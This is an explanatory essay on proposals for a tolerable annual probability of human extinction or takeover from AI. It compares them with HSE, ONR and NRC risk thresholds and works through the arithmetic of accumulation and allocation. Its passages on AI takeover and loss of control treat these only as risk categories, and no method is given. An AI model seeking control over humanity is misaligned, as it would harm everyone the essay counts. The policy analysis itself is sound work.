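# Setting a tolerable probability of human extinction from AI

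## What a tolerable probability is and how safety regulators use one

A tolerable probability of human extinction from AI is a proposed limit on the chance that artificial intelligence kills everyone. Regulators already set similar limits for accidents in nuclear power, aviation and the chemical industry. Some researchers want a rule for advanced AI that would let a company train or release a system only if the estimated chance of extinction stayed below a stated number. Some of their proposals also cover AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against its will, whether or not people die.

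"Tolerable" is a technical term from British safety regulation. A tolerable risk is one that people put up with for the sake of some benefit, on the understanding that someone is assessing it properly and keeping it down. The usage goes back to 1986, when Sir Frank Layfield's report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk to workers and the public. HSE later described both the word and this attitude to industrial risk as new.

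The question has become a public one for AI because senior researchers give high estimates of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads the alignment science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%, as Axios reported in *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* in September 2026. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes extinction. Yet no government or regulator has said what chance would be acceptable. According to Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, whereas AI has relied mainly on companies governing themselves. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised to set out thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable. *Risk thresholds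 for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) points out that the wording let them define those thresholds by what a model can do or by the safeguards around it, without estimating risk.

### Risk, and how to write very small probabilities

Safety engineers define risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and its severity. A risk threshold is a stated limit on risk, above which an activity may not go ahead without changes. Most risk thresholds cover a range of severities, from one death to thousands. An extinction limit is a risk threshold for a single, fixed severity, so only the probability remains to be set.

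The probabilities are often so small that engineers write them as powers of ten. One in a hundred is 10^-2, one in 10,000 is 10^-4, one in a million is 10^-6 and one in 100 million is 10^-8. The figure after the minus sign is the number of zeros. Increasing it by one makes the risk ten times smaller, so 10^-6 is a hundred times as large as 10^-8. Values in between need a multiplier, so one in 5,000 is 2 × 10^-4. A 10% chance is 10^-1.

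A probability also needs a period of time, or some other unit of exposure, before anyone can compare it with another. US aviation guidance holds that failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should have a probability of no more than 10^-9 per flight-hour. Most of the figures for industrial plants are per year. Hubinger's figure covers ten years, and a 10% chance spread evenly over a decade comes to about 1%, or 10^-2, a year. Hinton's range, as Axios gives it, has no period, so converting it to a yearly figure requires an assumption about when the danger would come.

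### Two lines, with a duty to reduce risk between them

Many industries use an upper and a lower risk threshold. The standard British account is HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). HSE applies the thresholds first to individual risk, the yearly probability that a hazard kills a given person. For a member of the public on whom somebody else imposes the risk, the thresholds are as follows:

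| Region | Risk of death per year | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Above 10^-4 | The operator must reduce the risk or stop, whatever the benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to continue |
| Tolerable | Between 10^-4 and 10^-6 | The operator must assess the risk, make it as low as reasonably practicable and review it from time to time |
| Broadly acceptable | Below 10^-6 | The regulator usually asks for nothing further |

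For workers the upper line is ten times higher, at 10^-3, and the lower line is the same.

HSE justifies the lower line by comparing it with everyday risks. People in Britain face a background risk of death of about 10^-2 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and accept hazards such as mains electricity that kill roughly one person in a million each year. The upper line is based on the activities that are hardest to control and on international agreements. In practice it is rarely a constraint. Farming, forestry and fishing on inland waters killed about 1 in 13,000 of their workers in 1999–2000, well below the limit of 1 in 1,000. An event that kills everyone kills each person, so Hubinger's estimate of about 10^-2 a year can be compared with the upper limit for the public, and it is a hundred times higher.

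HSE calls the upper line an equity-based criterion, meaning that everyone has a right to a certain level of protection, whatever the benefit to others. Below that line, HSE mostly applies a utility-based criterion, which weighs costs against benefits. Somebody who thinks the benefits of AI could justify a chance of disaster above the upper line is therefore objecting to the equity-based criterion, or at least to where HSE drew the line.

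In the middle region, regulators apply the rule that risk must be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). An operator must keep reducing a risk until further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. Under HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document on major chemical hazards, operators had to consider what more they could do and explain why they had not done it. An operator who objected that a measure cost too much had to show that the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit. In 2008 HSE valued the prevention of one statistical death at about £1.65 million. Suppose a new safety valve would cost £5 million and prevent one expected death over the life of a plant. The valve would cost about three times its benefit, so an ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject it. Under ALARP the operator may still have to buy it, because the ratio of cost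 to benefit that operators must accept rises with the level of risk. That ratio might be little more than one near the lower line. The guidance mentions a suggested maximum of ten, but concedes that it was unclear how the ratio should rise in between.

The courts developed the gross disproportion test, and no statute defines "gross disproportion". In March 2026 the UK government committed, in *Building our nuclear nation*, to defining it for the nuclear industry and said it hoped to finish before the end of the year. Critics of ALARP have long complained that the rule is vague and encourages excessive caution. Its defenders value it because it presses operators who are already under the upper line to keep improving, which they would have no reason to do if the line were the only requirement.

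### Accidents that kill many people at once

Individual risk does not show whether deaths occur one at a time or together. Suppose one hazard in a town of a million people kills one resident every year, and another kills a thousand residents at once, on average once every thousand years. Each resident's yearly risk is 10^-6 from either hazard, but few people would regard the two as equivalent. Societal risk, the yearly probability of a single event that kills many people, distinguishes between them.

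Engineers display it on an F-N curve, a graph of the yearly frequency F of accidents that kill N or more people. TU Delft's *Risk Curve*, from a textbook of the Dutch technical university, builds one from two accidents. The first kills 10 people and has a probability of 10^-2 a year. The second kills 100 and has a probability of 10^-3 a year. To find the height of the curve at any N, add up the probabilities of every accident that kills at least that many:

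- For any N from 1 to 10, both accidents count, and the curve stands at 0.011 a year.
- For any N from 11 to 100, only the larger accident counts, and the curve drops to 0.001.
- Beyond 100 it falls to zero.

Both axes are usually marked in powers of ten because deaths and frequencies each span a wide range. The area under the curve is the average number of deaths a year, which is 0.2 here, with each accident contributing half.

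A regulator can then mark a limit on the same graph. HSE's limit is a single point. An accident that kills 50 people or more at a major industrial site is intolerable if its estimated frequency exceeds one in 5,000, or 2 × 10^-4, a year. The Delft example fails this test because its curve is at 10^-3 at N = 50, five times the limit. HSE's chemical guidance extended the point into a line by assuming a slope of minus one, which means an accident with ten times the deaths must be ten times rarer.

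HSE took that point from a judgement ministers made about Canvey Island, in the Thames estuary, where industrial plants stood close to homes. Experts estimated the risk of a major accident, Parliament discussed the reports, and ministers judged the risk just tolerable once the operators had made improvements. HSE warned that the figure applies directly only to major industrial installations, and may not hold even for a hazard such as a burst dam. Extinction is at the far right of the graph, where N is the whole human population, many powers of ten beyond any accident the ministers considered.

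### Legal limits and safety goals

A number's strictness doesn't determine whether it is legally binding, and Britain's nuclear rules contain both binding and non-binding numbers. Regulations limit the radiation dose a person may receive, and an operator who exceeds the limit breaks the law. The tolerability lines are not binding. HSE calls them guidelines to be interpreted with common sense, and the consultation draft of the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026) states that its risk framework has no legal status. Inspectors use these lines to decide what to examine most closely and when to consider enforcement. The underlying legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

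The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects installations to stay below an upper risk level, which for an individual's death from accidents is 10^-4 a year. An old plant above that level may keep running if the operator can show that no reasonably practicable improvement is available in the short term and has a plan to reduce the risk. Otherwise, inspectors consider shutting the plant or restricting what it does. For accidents that cause 100 or more deaths, ONR has a separate pair of levels, 10^-5 and 10^-7 a year, with the same status.

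A safety goal is a level of safety that a regulator aims for and uses to judge its rules and the plants under them. A compliance target is a number that a company must show it has met before it may proceed, so it requires much stronger evidence. Two competent people measuring a radiation dose with separate instruments should agree, but nobody can measure a yearly accident probability of 10^-7 with an instrument. Analysts calculate it by probabilistic risk assessment, which combines the probabilities of the separate failures that would have to occur together. ONR wants the inputs to be best estimates.

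Regulators can also come to treat a goal as a requirement. In the same March paper, the British government complained that ONR's guidance had set a target of 0.02 millisieverts a year for the public's radiation exposure from nuclear sites, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 from all sources. The government said this target had led regulators to demand expensive upgrades with no benefit to health. In its draft, ONR now tells inspectors that the lower lines show where to stop looking and are not objectives.

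### Compute, capability and risk thresholds in AI

AI companies and legislators already use thresholds, but most are not tolerable probabilities. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, classify these thresholds by what they measure.

A compute threshold applies to the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for example, classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetical operations (a 1 followed by 25 zeros) as posing systemic risk, and places extra duties on their providers. Developers can measure compute easily and forecast it before training starts. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter to pick out models that need a closer look.

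A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers extra safety measures, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all published policies built on such thresholds by 2024. Capabilities are more closely tied to harm than compute is, and testers can evaluate them more easily than risk, but they are still a proxy for risk. Risk also depends on who can access the model, how many people want to misuse it, and how well society has prepared. For example, a dangerous model poses much less risk on a guarded server with twenty approved users than when anyone can download it.

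A risk threshold is defined in terms of a harm and its likelihood. Koessler and colleagues argue that this makes it, in principle, the right basis for deciding when a system needs more safety measures. It would let a regulator hold cyberattacks and engineered diseases to the same standard, in the same units, and it would set what counts as acceptable before a company has a finished product to defend. But estimates of AI risk are still highly unreliable. The term can also be confusing, because OpenAI's 2023 policy used "risk thresholds" for levels that it defined by capabilities.

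A risk threshold can be used in a decision in two ways. Other industries usually apply it directly. A company estimates the risk of what it is about to do and, if the estimate exceeds the threshold, adds safety measures and estimates again. It goes ahead only when the estimate is low enough. The decision therefore depends entirely on the estimate for that one system.

On the indirect route, the risk threshold helps to set capability thresholds. Once the tolerable level of risk has been chosen, analysts build a risk model of how a system's abilities could lead to the harm. They use it to work out the level of ability at which the risk would pass the limit, which becomes the capability threshold, and the safety measures that would bring the risk back under the limit. The developer then tests what its system can do and applies those measures once the system reaches the threshold, without recalculating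 the probability of disaster. US nuclear regulators do something similar when they use their safety goals to judge whether power plants in general need new requirements.

Koessler and colleagues recommend the indirect route as the main one for now, with direct comparison as one consideration among several. Even in the indirect route, they want the risk threshold to inform the choice of capability threshold without dictating it. This seems sensible given the state of the estimates, but the analysts who draw up the rule still need to estimate a probability, and a mistake in it carries over to every system the rule covers. When Koessler and colleagues examined companies' policies in 2024, the companies had mostly not attempted this step. The companies asked whether a capability could lead to large-scale harm but seldom how likely that harm was, so it was unclear what level of risk their thresholds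 allowed.

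## The limits proposed for AI and what each one counts

Individual researchers have put forward most of the proposed limits, in interviews, blog posts and testimony. Their limits range from one in a billion a year to one in fifty. They differ partly because the researchers disagree about how much danger AI's benefits could justify, and partly because they are limiting different events over different periods.

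### Stuart Russell's one in 100 million a year

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of the field's standard textbook, wants the strictest limit of the group. In the *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), prepared for a US Senate forum, he began without a number, asking that developers show regulators that a system is safe before releasing it, as makers of aircraft and medicines must. He conceded that "safe" was too poorly defined to be a requirement. As a minimum, he suggested proofs that a system would not do specific things, such as copy itself or break into other computers.

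By December 2025 Russell had proposed a limit of one in 100 million a year, but he applied it to different events and gave different reasons for it. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute on 2 December, quotes him asking AI companies for proof that they can reduce the yearly risk of losing control of AI to that level. He described this as in line with the requirements for nuclear reactors. The same day, he gave pre-trial testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI* quotes at length. He applied the limit to extinction in that testimony, saying he thought the human race would accept a risk of about one in 100 million a year as reasonable. He said the risk from AI should be no worse than the background risk from asteroids.

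Russell explained the nuclear comparison more fully in a December 2025 interview with the journalist Damian Whitworth, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*. If people accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a meltdown each year, he argued, then the acceptable chance of extinction has to be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. It is hard to dispute that a worse outcome calls for a lower limit, but his choice of how much lower is less well supported. Russell's limit for extinction is 10 to 100 times lower than the one for a meltdown, although extinction would kill vastly more than 100 times as many people, and he gives no reason in the interview for stopping there. HSE's chemical guidance, which set a limit ten times lower for an accident with ten times the deaths, would lead to a far lower number.

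The meltdown risk he starts from also varies. In *The men who made AI think it might kill us all*, Koch reports the accepted risk of a meltdown as one in a million a year, with the limit for extinction unchanged at one in 100 million. The stricter meltdown figure, one in 10 million, happens to equal the lower of the two levels that Britain's nuclear regulator applies to accidents causing 100 or more deaths, though a meltdown need not kill anyone.

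Russell concluded in the interview that today's AI systems are "100,000 to a million times too dangerous to allow". Whitworth also lists estimates of the danger from three executives: 10% from Sundar Pichai of Google, 20% from Musk and 25% from Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The interview gives no period for these estimates, and Amodei's covers any catastrophic harm to humanity, which is broader than extinction. Dividing even the lowest estimate by Russell's limits gives a ratio of 10 million to 100 million. Russell's lower range would be correct if the risk from AI were 10^-3 a year, which is roughly a 10% chance spread over a century. If the 10% were spread over a decade, AI would be a million to ten million times too dangerous. AI far exceeds Russell's limits on any of these readings, but the size of the excess depends on assumptions he did not state.

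NTD's *OpenAI Trial Disallows Testimony on AI Extinction Scenarios* (2026) reports that on 30 April 2026 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers barred Stuart Russell from discussing extinction or catastrophe before the jury in Musk's OpenAI case. She said the trial was not about the safety of AI. Russell testified the following Monday, according to eWeek's *Stuart Russell's 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk's OpenAI Case* (2026). SecurityWeek reports that he called the "winner take all" struggle over AI a threat to humanity. The figure of one in 100 million comes from his earlier testimony.

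Russell asked governments to set a separate limit "for each type of consequence" in an interview for NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World*. He gave two examples at a January 2026 webinar, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech* (2026). An AI system passing itself off as a human once a month might be tolerable, while the standard for extinction should be perhaps one in 100 million a year. He says technology companies reply that they don't know how to comply with any requirement on risk, so regulators should not impose one.

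### Limits that allow more for AI's benefits

In *Why am I not terrified of AI?* (2023), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was then working on safety at OpenAI, described his "Faust parameter". Named after the scholar of legend who traded his soul for knowledge, it is the probability of existential catastrophe he would accept in exchange for learning the answers to humanity's greatest questions. He said it might be as high as 2%, which is two million times as large as Russell's number, although for a different kind of bargain.

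The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, reads Aaronson's parameter as a rule for policy. On this reading, if continued AI development has less than a 2% chance of causing extinction, Aaronson does not think the danger justifies halting it. Häggström also reports a second reason for the number, that AI might save us from other dangers that threaten humanity anyway.

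Some of Aaronson's readers took the 2% for a forecast. In reply, he forecast a chance of around 2% as well that the race to build generative AI plays a central causal role in human extinction. He thought it was about as likely, or more likely, to play a central role in saving humanity. Even before AI, he had thought the chance of an existential catastrophe in the coming century was much higher than 2%, because of nuclear war, climate change and ecological collapse. On balance he favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

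Joseph Miller proposed a limit for each new model in a 2024 debate on the Effective Altruism Forum. He had written a post explaining why he joined protests by PauseAI, a campaign to halt the development of more powerful AI, and a reader asked at what level of risk he would be content for development to resume. He answered that, given AI's potential benefits, he could accept a roughly 1 in 10,000 risk of extinction "for each new GPT". He guessed that GPT-5, then unreleased, would carry about that much risk, so he could accept its release followed by a pause. He too counted the chance that AI would reduce other threats to humanity's survival, though he suspected it would increase them first.

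Häggström declines to name his own limit, but he says it is far above 10^-30, because crossing a street might have a greater chance than that of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe. He also puts it far below the present risk from AI, which he judges to be in double-digit percentages. He tests one value in between, 10^-6, by multiplying it by the world's population of eight billion. This gives 8,000 expected deaths, which he calls "an awful lot of corpses" for a single product. He gives this result serious weight but does not treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about multiplying a very small probability by a very large loss.

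The last column of the table applies the same multiplication to each proposal.

| Proposal | Event | Period | Limit | Stated reason | Expected deaths at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russell, 2025, in Cumming | Loss of control | Each year | 10^-8 | Matches requirements for reactors | Up to 80 a year |
| Russell, 2025, in PC Gamer | Extinction | Each year | About 10^-8 | No worse than the risk from asteroids | 80 a year |
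| Russell, 2025, in Whitworth | Extinction | Each year | 10^-8 to 10^-9 | Must be stricter than for a meltdown | 8 to 80 a year |
| Miller, 2024 | Extinction | Each new GPT | 10^-4 | AI's benefits | 800,000 per model |
| Aaronson, 2023 | Existential catastrophe | Once | Up to 2 × 10^-2 | Answers to humanity's greatest questions | Up to 160 million |

None of these people was drafting a regulation. A regulator would have to define the event, the causes that count and the time period before it could enforce any of the numbers.

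### Extinction, takeover and the causes that count

Russell uses a limit of one in 100 million (10^-8) for both loss of control and extinction, but the two limits would permit different amounts of risk. If half of all losses of control ended in extinction, a 10^-8 limit on losing control would cap the risk of extinction by that route at 5 × 10^-9, while a 10^-8 limit on extinction would allow a 2 × 10^-8 risk of losing control. If only one loss of control in a thousand killed everyone, the extinction limit would allow a yearly risk of losing control as high as 10^-5.

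Extinction has the advantage of being a clear event, but an extinction limit doesn't count a future in which people survive under the permanent rule of machines, which many of those who worry about AI regard as a comparable disaster. A limit on AI takeover covers that future but not one in which a terrorist uses an obedient AI system to design a disease that kills everybody. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants companies to calculate the probability of losing control of AI, which he calls the "Compton constant" in *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*. That calculation would also leave out the terrorist. A regulator worried about both extinction and AI takeover would need to limit the probability that either happens.

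Public estimates of the danger seldom make clear which outcomes they count. When AI researchers give a probability of "doom", some mean extinction while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes. Sebastian Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, criticises the phrase in his title, which he had found in the public debate. He asks which outcomes count as similarly bad and objects that "AI" is too vague to name a hazard. A forecaster can work with vague terms, but a company facing a legal limit would need to know which systems and outcomes to include in its calculation.

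It is harder to decide which causes should count. Aaronson expects AI to have some part in any future catastrophe because it will be involved in everything people do. He imagines that the survivors would still argue about how large that part was. He compares this with the 2016 American election, where one can plausibly blame Facebook's recommendation algorithm for the result, although few people would call it the main cause. Counting any involvement would bring almost every future nuclear war under the AI limit, while counting only AI systems that act on their own would leave out the terrorist's disease. Aaronson's forecast covers cases in which AI has a central causal role. This is a sensible middle course for a blog post, but an inspector would find it difficult to apply. Koessler and colleagues therefore put choosing the scenarios before choosing the number.

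### Total risk and added risk

Limiting the increase in risk is one way to avoid the argument over causes. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a rule that an AI system must not raise the chance of a given amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. For extinction, an analyst would estimate the chance with and without the system, and the difference would count against the limit. The terrorist's disease would then count to the extent that the system made it more likely, and nobody would have to decide whether AI was the central cause.

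A limit on the net increase in risk requires the analyst to say what the world would be like without the system, and AI's possible benefits complicate that comparison. Suppose that other dangers had a 10% chance of destroying humanity this century, and that advanced AI would cut this to 5% while adding a separate 2% risk. The overall chance would fall from 10% to just under 7%. AI would therefore meet any limit on the net increase, but it would meet a limit on the danger from AI alone only if that limit were at least 2%. Russell's comparisons concern only the danger from AI, while Aaronson's case for going ahead rests partly on the net effect.

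It is defensible to count AI's benefits either when setting the limit or when estimating the risk, but a regulator that did both could count the same benefit twice. For example, it might raise the limit because AI might prevent pandemics, then let a developer subtract the prevented pandemics from its risk estimate. Koessler and colleagues note that risk in this setting usually means harm alone, and that benefits are considered when somebody chooses how much risk to accept.

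Competition creates another difficulty. Whitworth reports that the head of one leading AI company told Russell no firm could leave the race, and that Russell added that any chief executive who tried to slow down would be replaced. A developer can therefore argue that its new model adds almost nothing to the danger, because a rival would release something similar a few months later. Ten developers could each be correct in saying this about their own model, even if the ten together created the whole risk. To count that risk, the rule would have to measure it against a baseline in which none of them releases such a model.

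### Yearly rates and one-time gambles

The numbers in the table are even further apart than they look. At Russell's limit of 10^-8 a year, the accumulated risk would take about two million years to reach Aaronson's 2%. At Miller's limit, it would reach 2% after about 200 models. If one new GPT appeared each year, Miller's limit would allow 10,000 times as much risk per year as Russell's.

A yearly rate suits a nuclear reactor because one year of operation is much like the next. A reactor with a meltdown risk of 10^-7 a year has a risk of about 3 × 10^-6 over thirty years. The danger from AI may instead be concentrated in a single step, such as the first deployment of a system capable of taking control. Suppose that deployment carried a 10^-6 chance of extinction and the danger then disappeared. The risk would be a hundred times Russell's limit if measured over the year of deployment, but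 it would just meet the limit, at 10^-8 a year, if averaged over the following century. Averaged over a thousand years, even a 10^-5 chance of extinction would meet it. A developer that could choose the averaging period could therefore meet almost any yearly limit.

In the Whitworth interview, Russell compares the arrival of superhuman AI to the whole world boarding a plane that takes off and never lands. The plane could crash on take-off or at any time afterwards, so in this analogy the danger has a one-time part and a continuing part. One limit cannot easily control both. A regulator could set one limit for the arrival itself and another for each later year. If these were 10^-6 and 10^-8 per year, the total risk over a century would be about 2 × 10^-6, with half of it coming from the arrival.

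### Many releases

Another option is to apply the limit to each decision. Koessler and colleagues expect much of the danger from advanced AI to come from a small number of decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model, and a regulator can intervene at those points. Miller proposes a limit of this type, but the risk accumulates across decisions.

Häggström makes this objection to anybody who would use a Faust parameter to approve releases. If 2% is acceptable for GPT-5, it would presumably be acceptable for GPT-6, for GPT-7 and for each new model from OpenAI's competitors. When each release has a probability p of causing catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe in n releases is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 2% this gives:

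- 18% after 10 releases
- 51% after 35 releases
- 87% after 100 releases

The objection rules out 2% as a limit for every new model, but it does not apply to Aaronson's original bargain, in which humanity takes the 2% risk only once. *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes a similar point about people's reasons for accepting the risk. Someone who accepts a chance of extinction once, for a good enough benefit, may be persuaded to accept it repeatedly.

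In the formula, p is the chance that a release causes catastrophe given that the earlier ones did not. That chance could fall as releases pass without harm. Suppose all the danger depended on one unknown fact, such as whether current training methods produce hostile systems at all, and the first release would reveal it. Experts might put the chance of catastrophe at 2%. If the first release passed safely, later ones would add no risk, and the total would stay at 2% however many followed. The chance could also rise, since later models will be more capable and could each be more dangerous than the last. A regulator can't tell which of these situations it is in from separate estimates for each model. It would need both an estimate and a limit for the whole series.

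Counting by model also gives developers a reason to manipulate what counts as a model. Miller wrote of "each new GPT" when a new GPT meant a new generation of the technology. Under a limit per release, a minor update would get the same risk allowance as a new generation. A developer could combine a year's improvements into one release to need fewer approvals, or split a dangerous advance into several small releases to get several allowances.

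Whoever sets a limit must also decide how long after a model's release a catastrophe still counts against it. Häggström observes that new abilities tend to keep emerging in advanced models for many months after deployment. A thief might copy a model and modify it years later. A developer that has published a model's weights, the numbers that allow anyone to run it, cannot recall them. A limit that covered only the first year would miss any later catastrophe, but with no end date, analysts would have to forecast how people might use a model decades from now. One compromise would be to keep counting until the developer had withdrawn every copy, which would mean counting indefinitely for a model with published weights.

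### Dividing the limit among developers

Suppose governments agreed to limit the total probability of human extinction from AI to 10^-6 a year, and ten developers each had four models in use. Dividing that limit equally would allow each developer 10^-7 a year and each model 2.5 × 10^-8. Each model's share would shrink as more models came into use. If each developer released four new models a year and kept each one in service for five years, 200 models would be in use at once, and each would be allowed only 5 × 10^-9.

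Safety regulators can often set a separate limit for each plant, because an accident at one plant mainly threatens the people who live near it. But every AI developer puts the same eight billion people at risk of extinction, and each person's risk is roughly the sum of the risks from all developers. So it matters whether Russell's 10^-8 is a limit on the total or on each system. His testimony is about what the human race would accept, which suggests a total. Koch, however, reports that he asked each developer to show, before deploying a product, that the risk of losing control is below a strict threshold, which sounds like a limit per product. If forty models each posed a risk of 10^-8 a year, their combined risk would be 4 × 10^-7 a year, forty times what a total limit of 10^-8 would allow.

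The way a regulator divides the ceiling would also change how developers behave. Equal shares for each company would encourage companies to split into subsidiaries, and each newcomer would reduce everyone else's allowance. Equal shares for each model would reward whoever released the most models. Handing out allowances in order of application would reward speed, which Russell and several of the executives he quotes already fear. An auction would avoid these problems, but the richest companies could buy the right to impose most of the risk.

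A national regulator cannot divide up a worldwide ceiling on its own. If one foreign developer ran a 1% yearly risk of causing extinction, that developer alone would exceed a yearly ceiling of 10^-6 by a factor of 10,000. Applied literally, the ceiling would require the regulator to refuse every domestic application, even though this might barely reduce the danger to its own citizens. The regulator could instead set a separate limit for domestic developers, but meeting that limit would not ensure that anyone's total risk was tolerable.

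## How nuclear regulators set and used their safety goals

Russell takes his standard from nuclear power. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's commercial reactors, adopted numerical safety goals in 1986. It had to decide how far to rely on probabilities that nobody could measure, and an AI regulator would face the same decision.

### From a poll of experts to a calculation

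In 1957 nobody knew how to calculate the chance of a reactor disaster. Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that a severe accident could kill 3,400 people. The Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, relied on a poll of experts to estimate how likely such an accident was. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the commission put the probability in the range of 10^-6 per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. Today's estimates of extinction risk from AI also rest on expert judgement.

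In 1972 the commission started a project to replace the poll with a calculation. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, directed about 60 people for three years. The NRC published their report in 1975 as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400.

The team used two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with a failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. A fault tree starts with the failure of a whole system and traces it back to the broken pumps, stuck valves and human errors that could cause it. Engineers have data on how often pumps and valves fail, so they can estimate the chance that a system fails even if that system has never failed before.

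Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 reactor-years. Two backup pumps each fail to start once in 100 attempts, and either one can keep the reactor core from melting. If the pumps fail independently, both fail once in 10,000 attempts, and the core melts with a probability of 10^-7 a year. But suppose one pump failure in ten has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Both pumps then fail about once in 1,000 attempts, and the probability of a melted core rises to about 10^-6 a year. An analyst who overlooks such failures can underestimate the risk by a factor of ten or more.

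Rasmussen's team reached these results for each reactor-year:

- A core melt: 1 in 20,000
- An accident that kills 10 or more people: 1 in 3 million
- An accident that kills 100 or more: 1 in 10 million
- An accident that kills 1,000 or more: 1 in 100 million

The deaths counted are those soon after the accident, excluding later deaths from cancer. The team thought the probabilities could be wrong by a factor of about five in either direction. It wrote in its executive summary that 100 reactors were as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 people, at one in a million a year.

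### The Lewis review

After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low, but they were certain that its margins of error were too narrow. The data were thin, some of the statistical methods were wrong, the study team had dealt inadequately with common-cause failures, and no analyst can prove that a list of possible accidents is complete. The reviewers also doubted the team's conclusion that fires and earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. Some errors overstated the risk, since the team had no way to credit operators for improvising in an emergency.

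The reviewers nevertheless called the method sound and wanted the NRC to use it more. They would allow subjective probabilities, which express a degree of belief, if the people supplying them had enough experience. Their example was horse racing, where the starting odds closely match the results over the long run. But bettors see the result of every race, whereas by 1978 no commercial reactor had suffered a core melt of the kind the study described. One reviewer, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the upper limit set by operating experience.

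The NRC accepted the criticism in January 1979, in a statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. It withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. It kept the method, and staff could still use the estimates to compare designs, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision. A staff survey, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) sent to a licensing appeal board, had found only three uses of WASH-1400 that needed reconsidering. The nuclear industry defended the study's numbers. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review*, which draws on reviews by the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, argues that they were too optimistic by less than a factor of four, if at all, and were probably too pessimistic.

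Ten weeks after the NRC's statement, about half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted. Lewis and colleagues had counted about 300 reactor-years of commercial experience with the largest reactors. At Rasmussen's estimated rate, the chance of a core melt in that time was 1.5%, or about 7% at the top of his margin of error. One accident can't prove the estimate wrong, but it gave little support to the claim that the numbers were too pessimistic.

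WASH-1400 was a better guide to the kind of accident to expect. Rasmussen's team had identified small coolant leaks and human error as important causes, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was giving both too little attention. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and leaked coolant, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Radiation killed nobody in the short term, which was also consistent with the study's estimate that the most likely core melt would kill fewer than one person.

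### Choosing the health goals

A presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident urged the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes the proposals that followed. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, suggested that a plant should add no more than 10^-5 a year to any person's risk of death. Chauncey Starr of the Electric Power Research Institute proposed an upper bound of 10^-4 and a design target of 10^-8. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the NRC's panel of outside experts, proposed pairs of limits and goals, and gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once.

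The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published draft safety goals in 1982, tried out a revised version for two years and issued its final policy in August 1986. The policy sets two qualitative goals. The first is that a nuclear plant should not add significantly to any individual's risk of death or illness. The second is that its risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to society's other risks.

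Two numerical objectives show whether a plant meets these goals:

- For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should be no more than 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should be no more than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes.

Accidents of all kinds killed roughly 1 in 2,000 Americans a year, so 0.1% of that risk is 5 × 10^-7 a year. Cancer killed about 1 in 500, which gives 2 × 10^-6. The accident figure is half the level that Britain's HSE treats as broadly acceptable.

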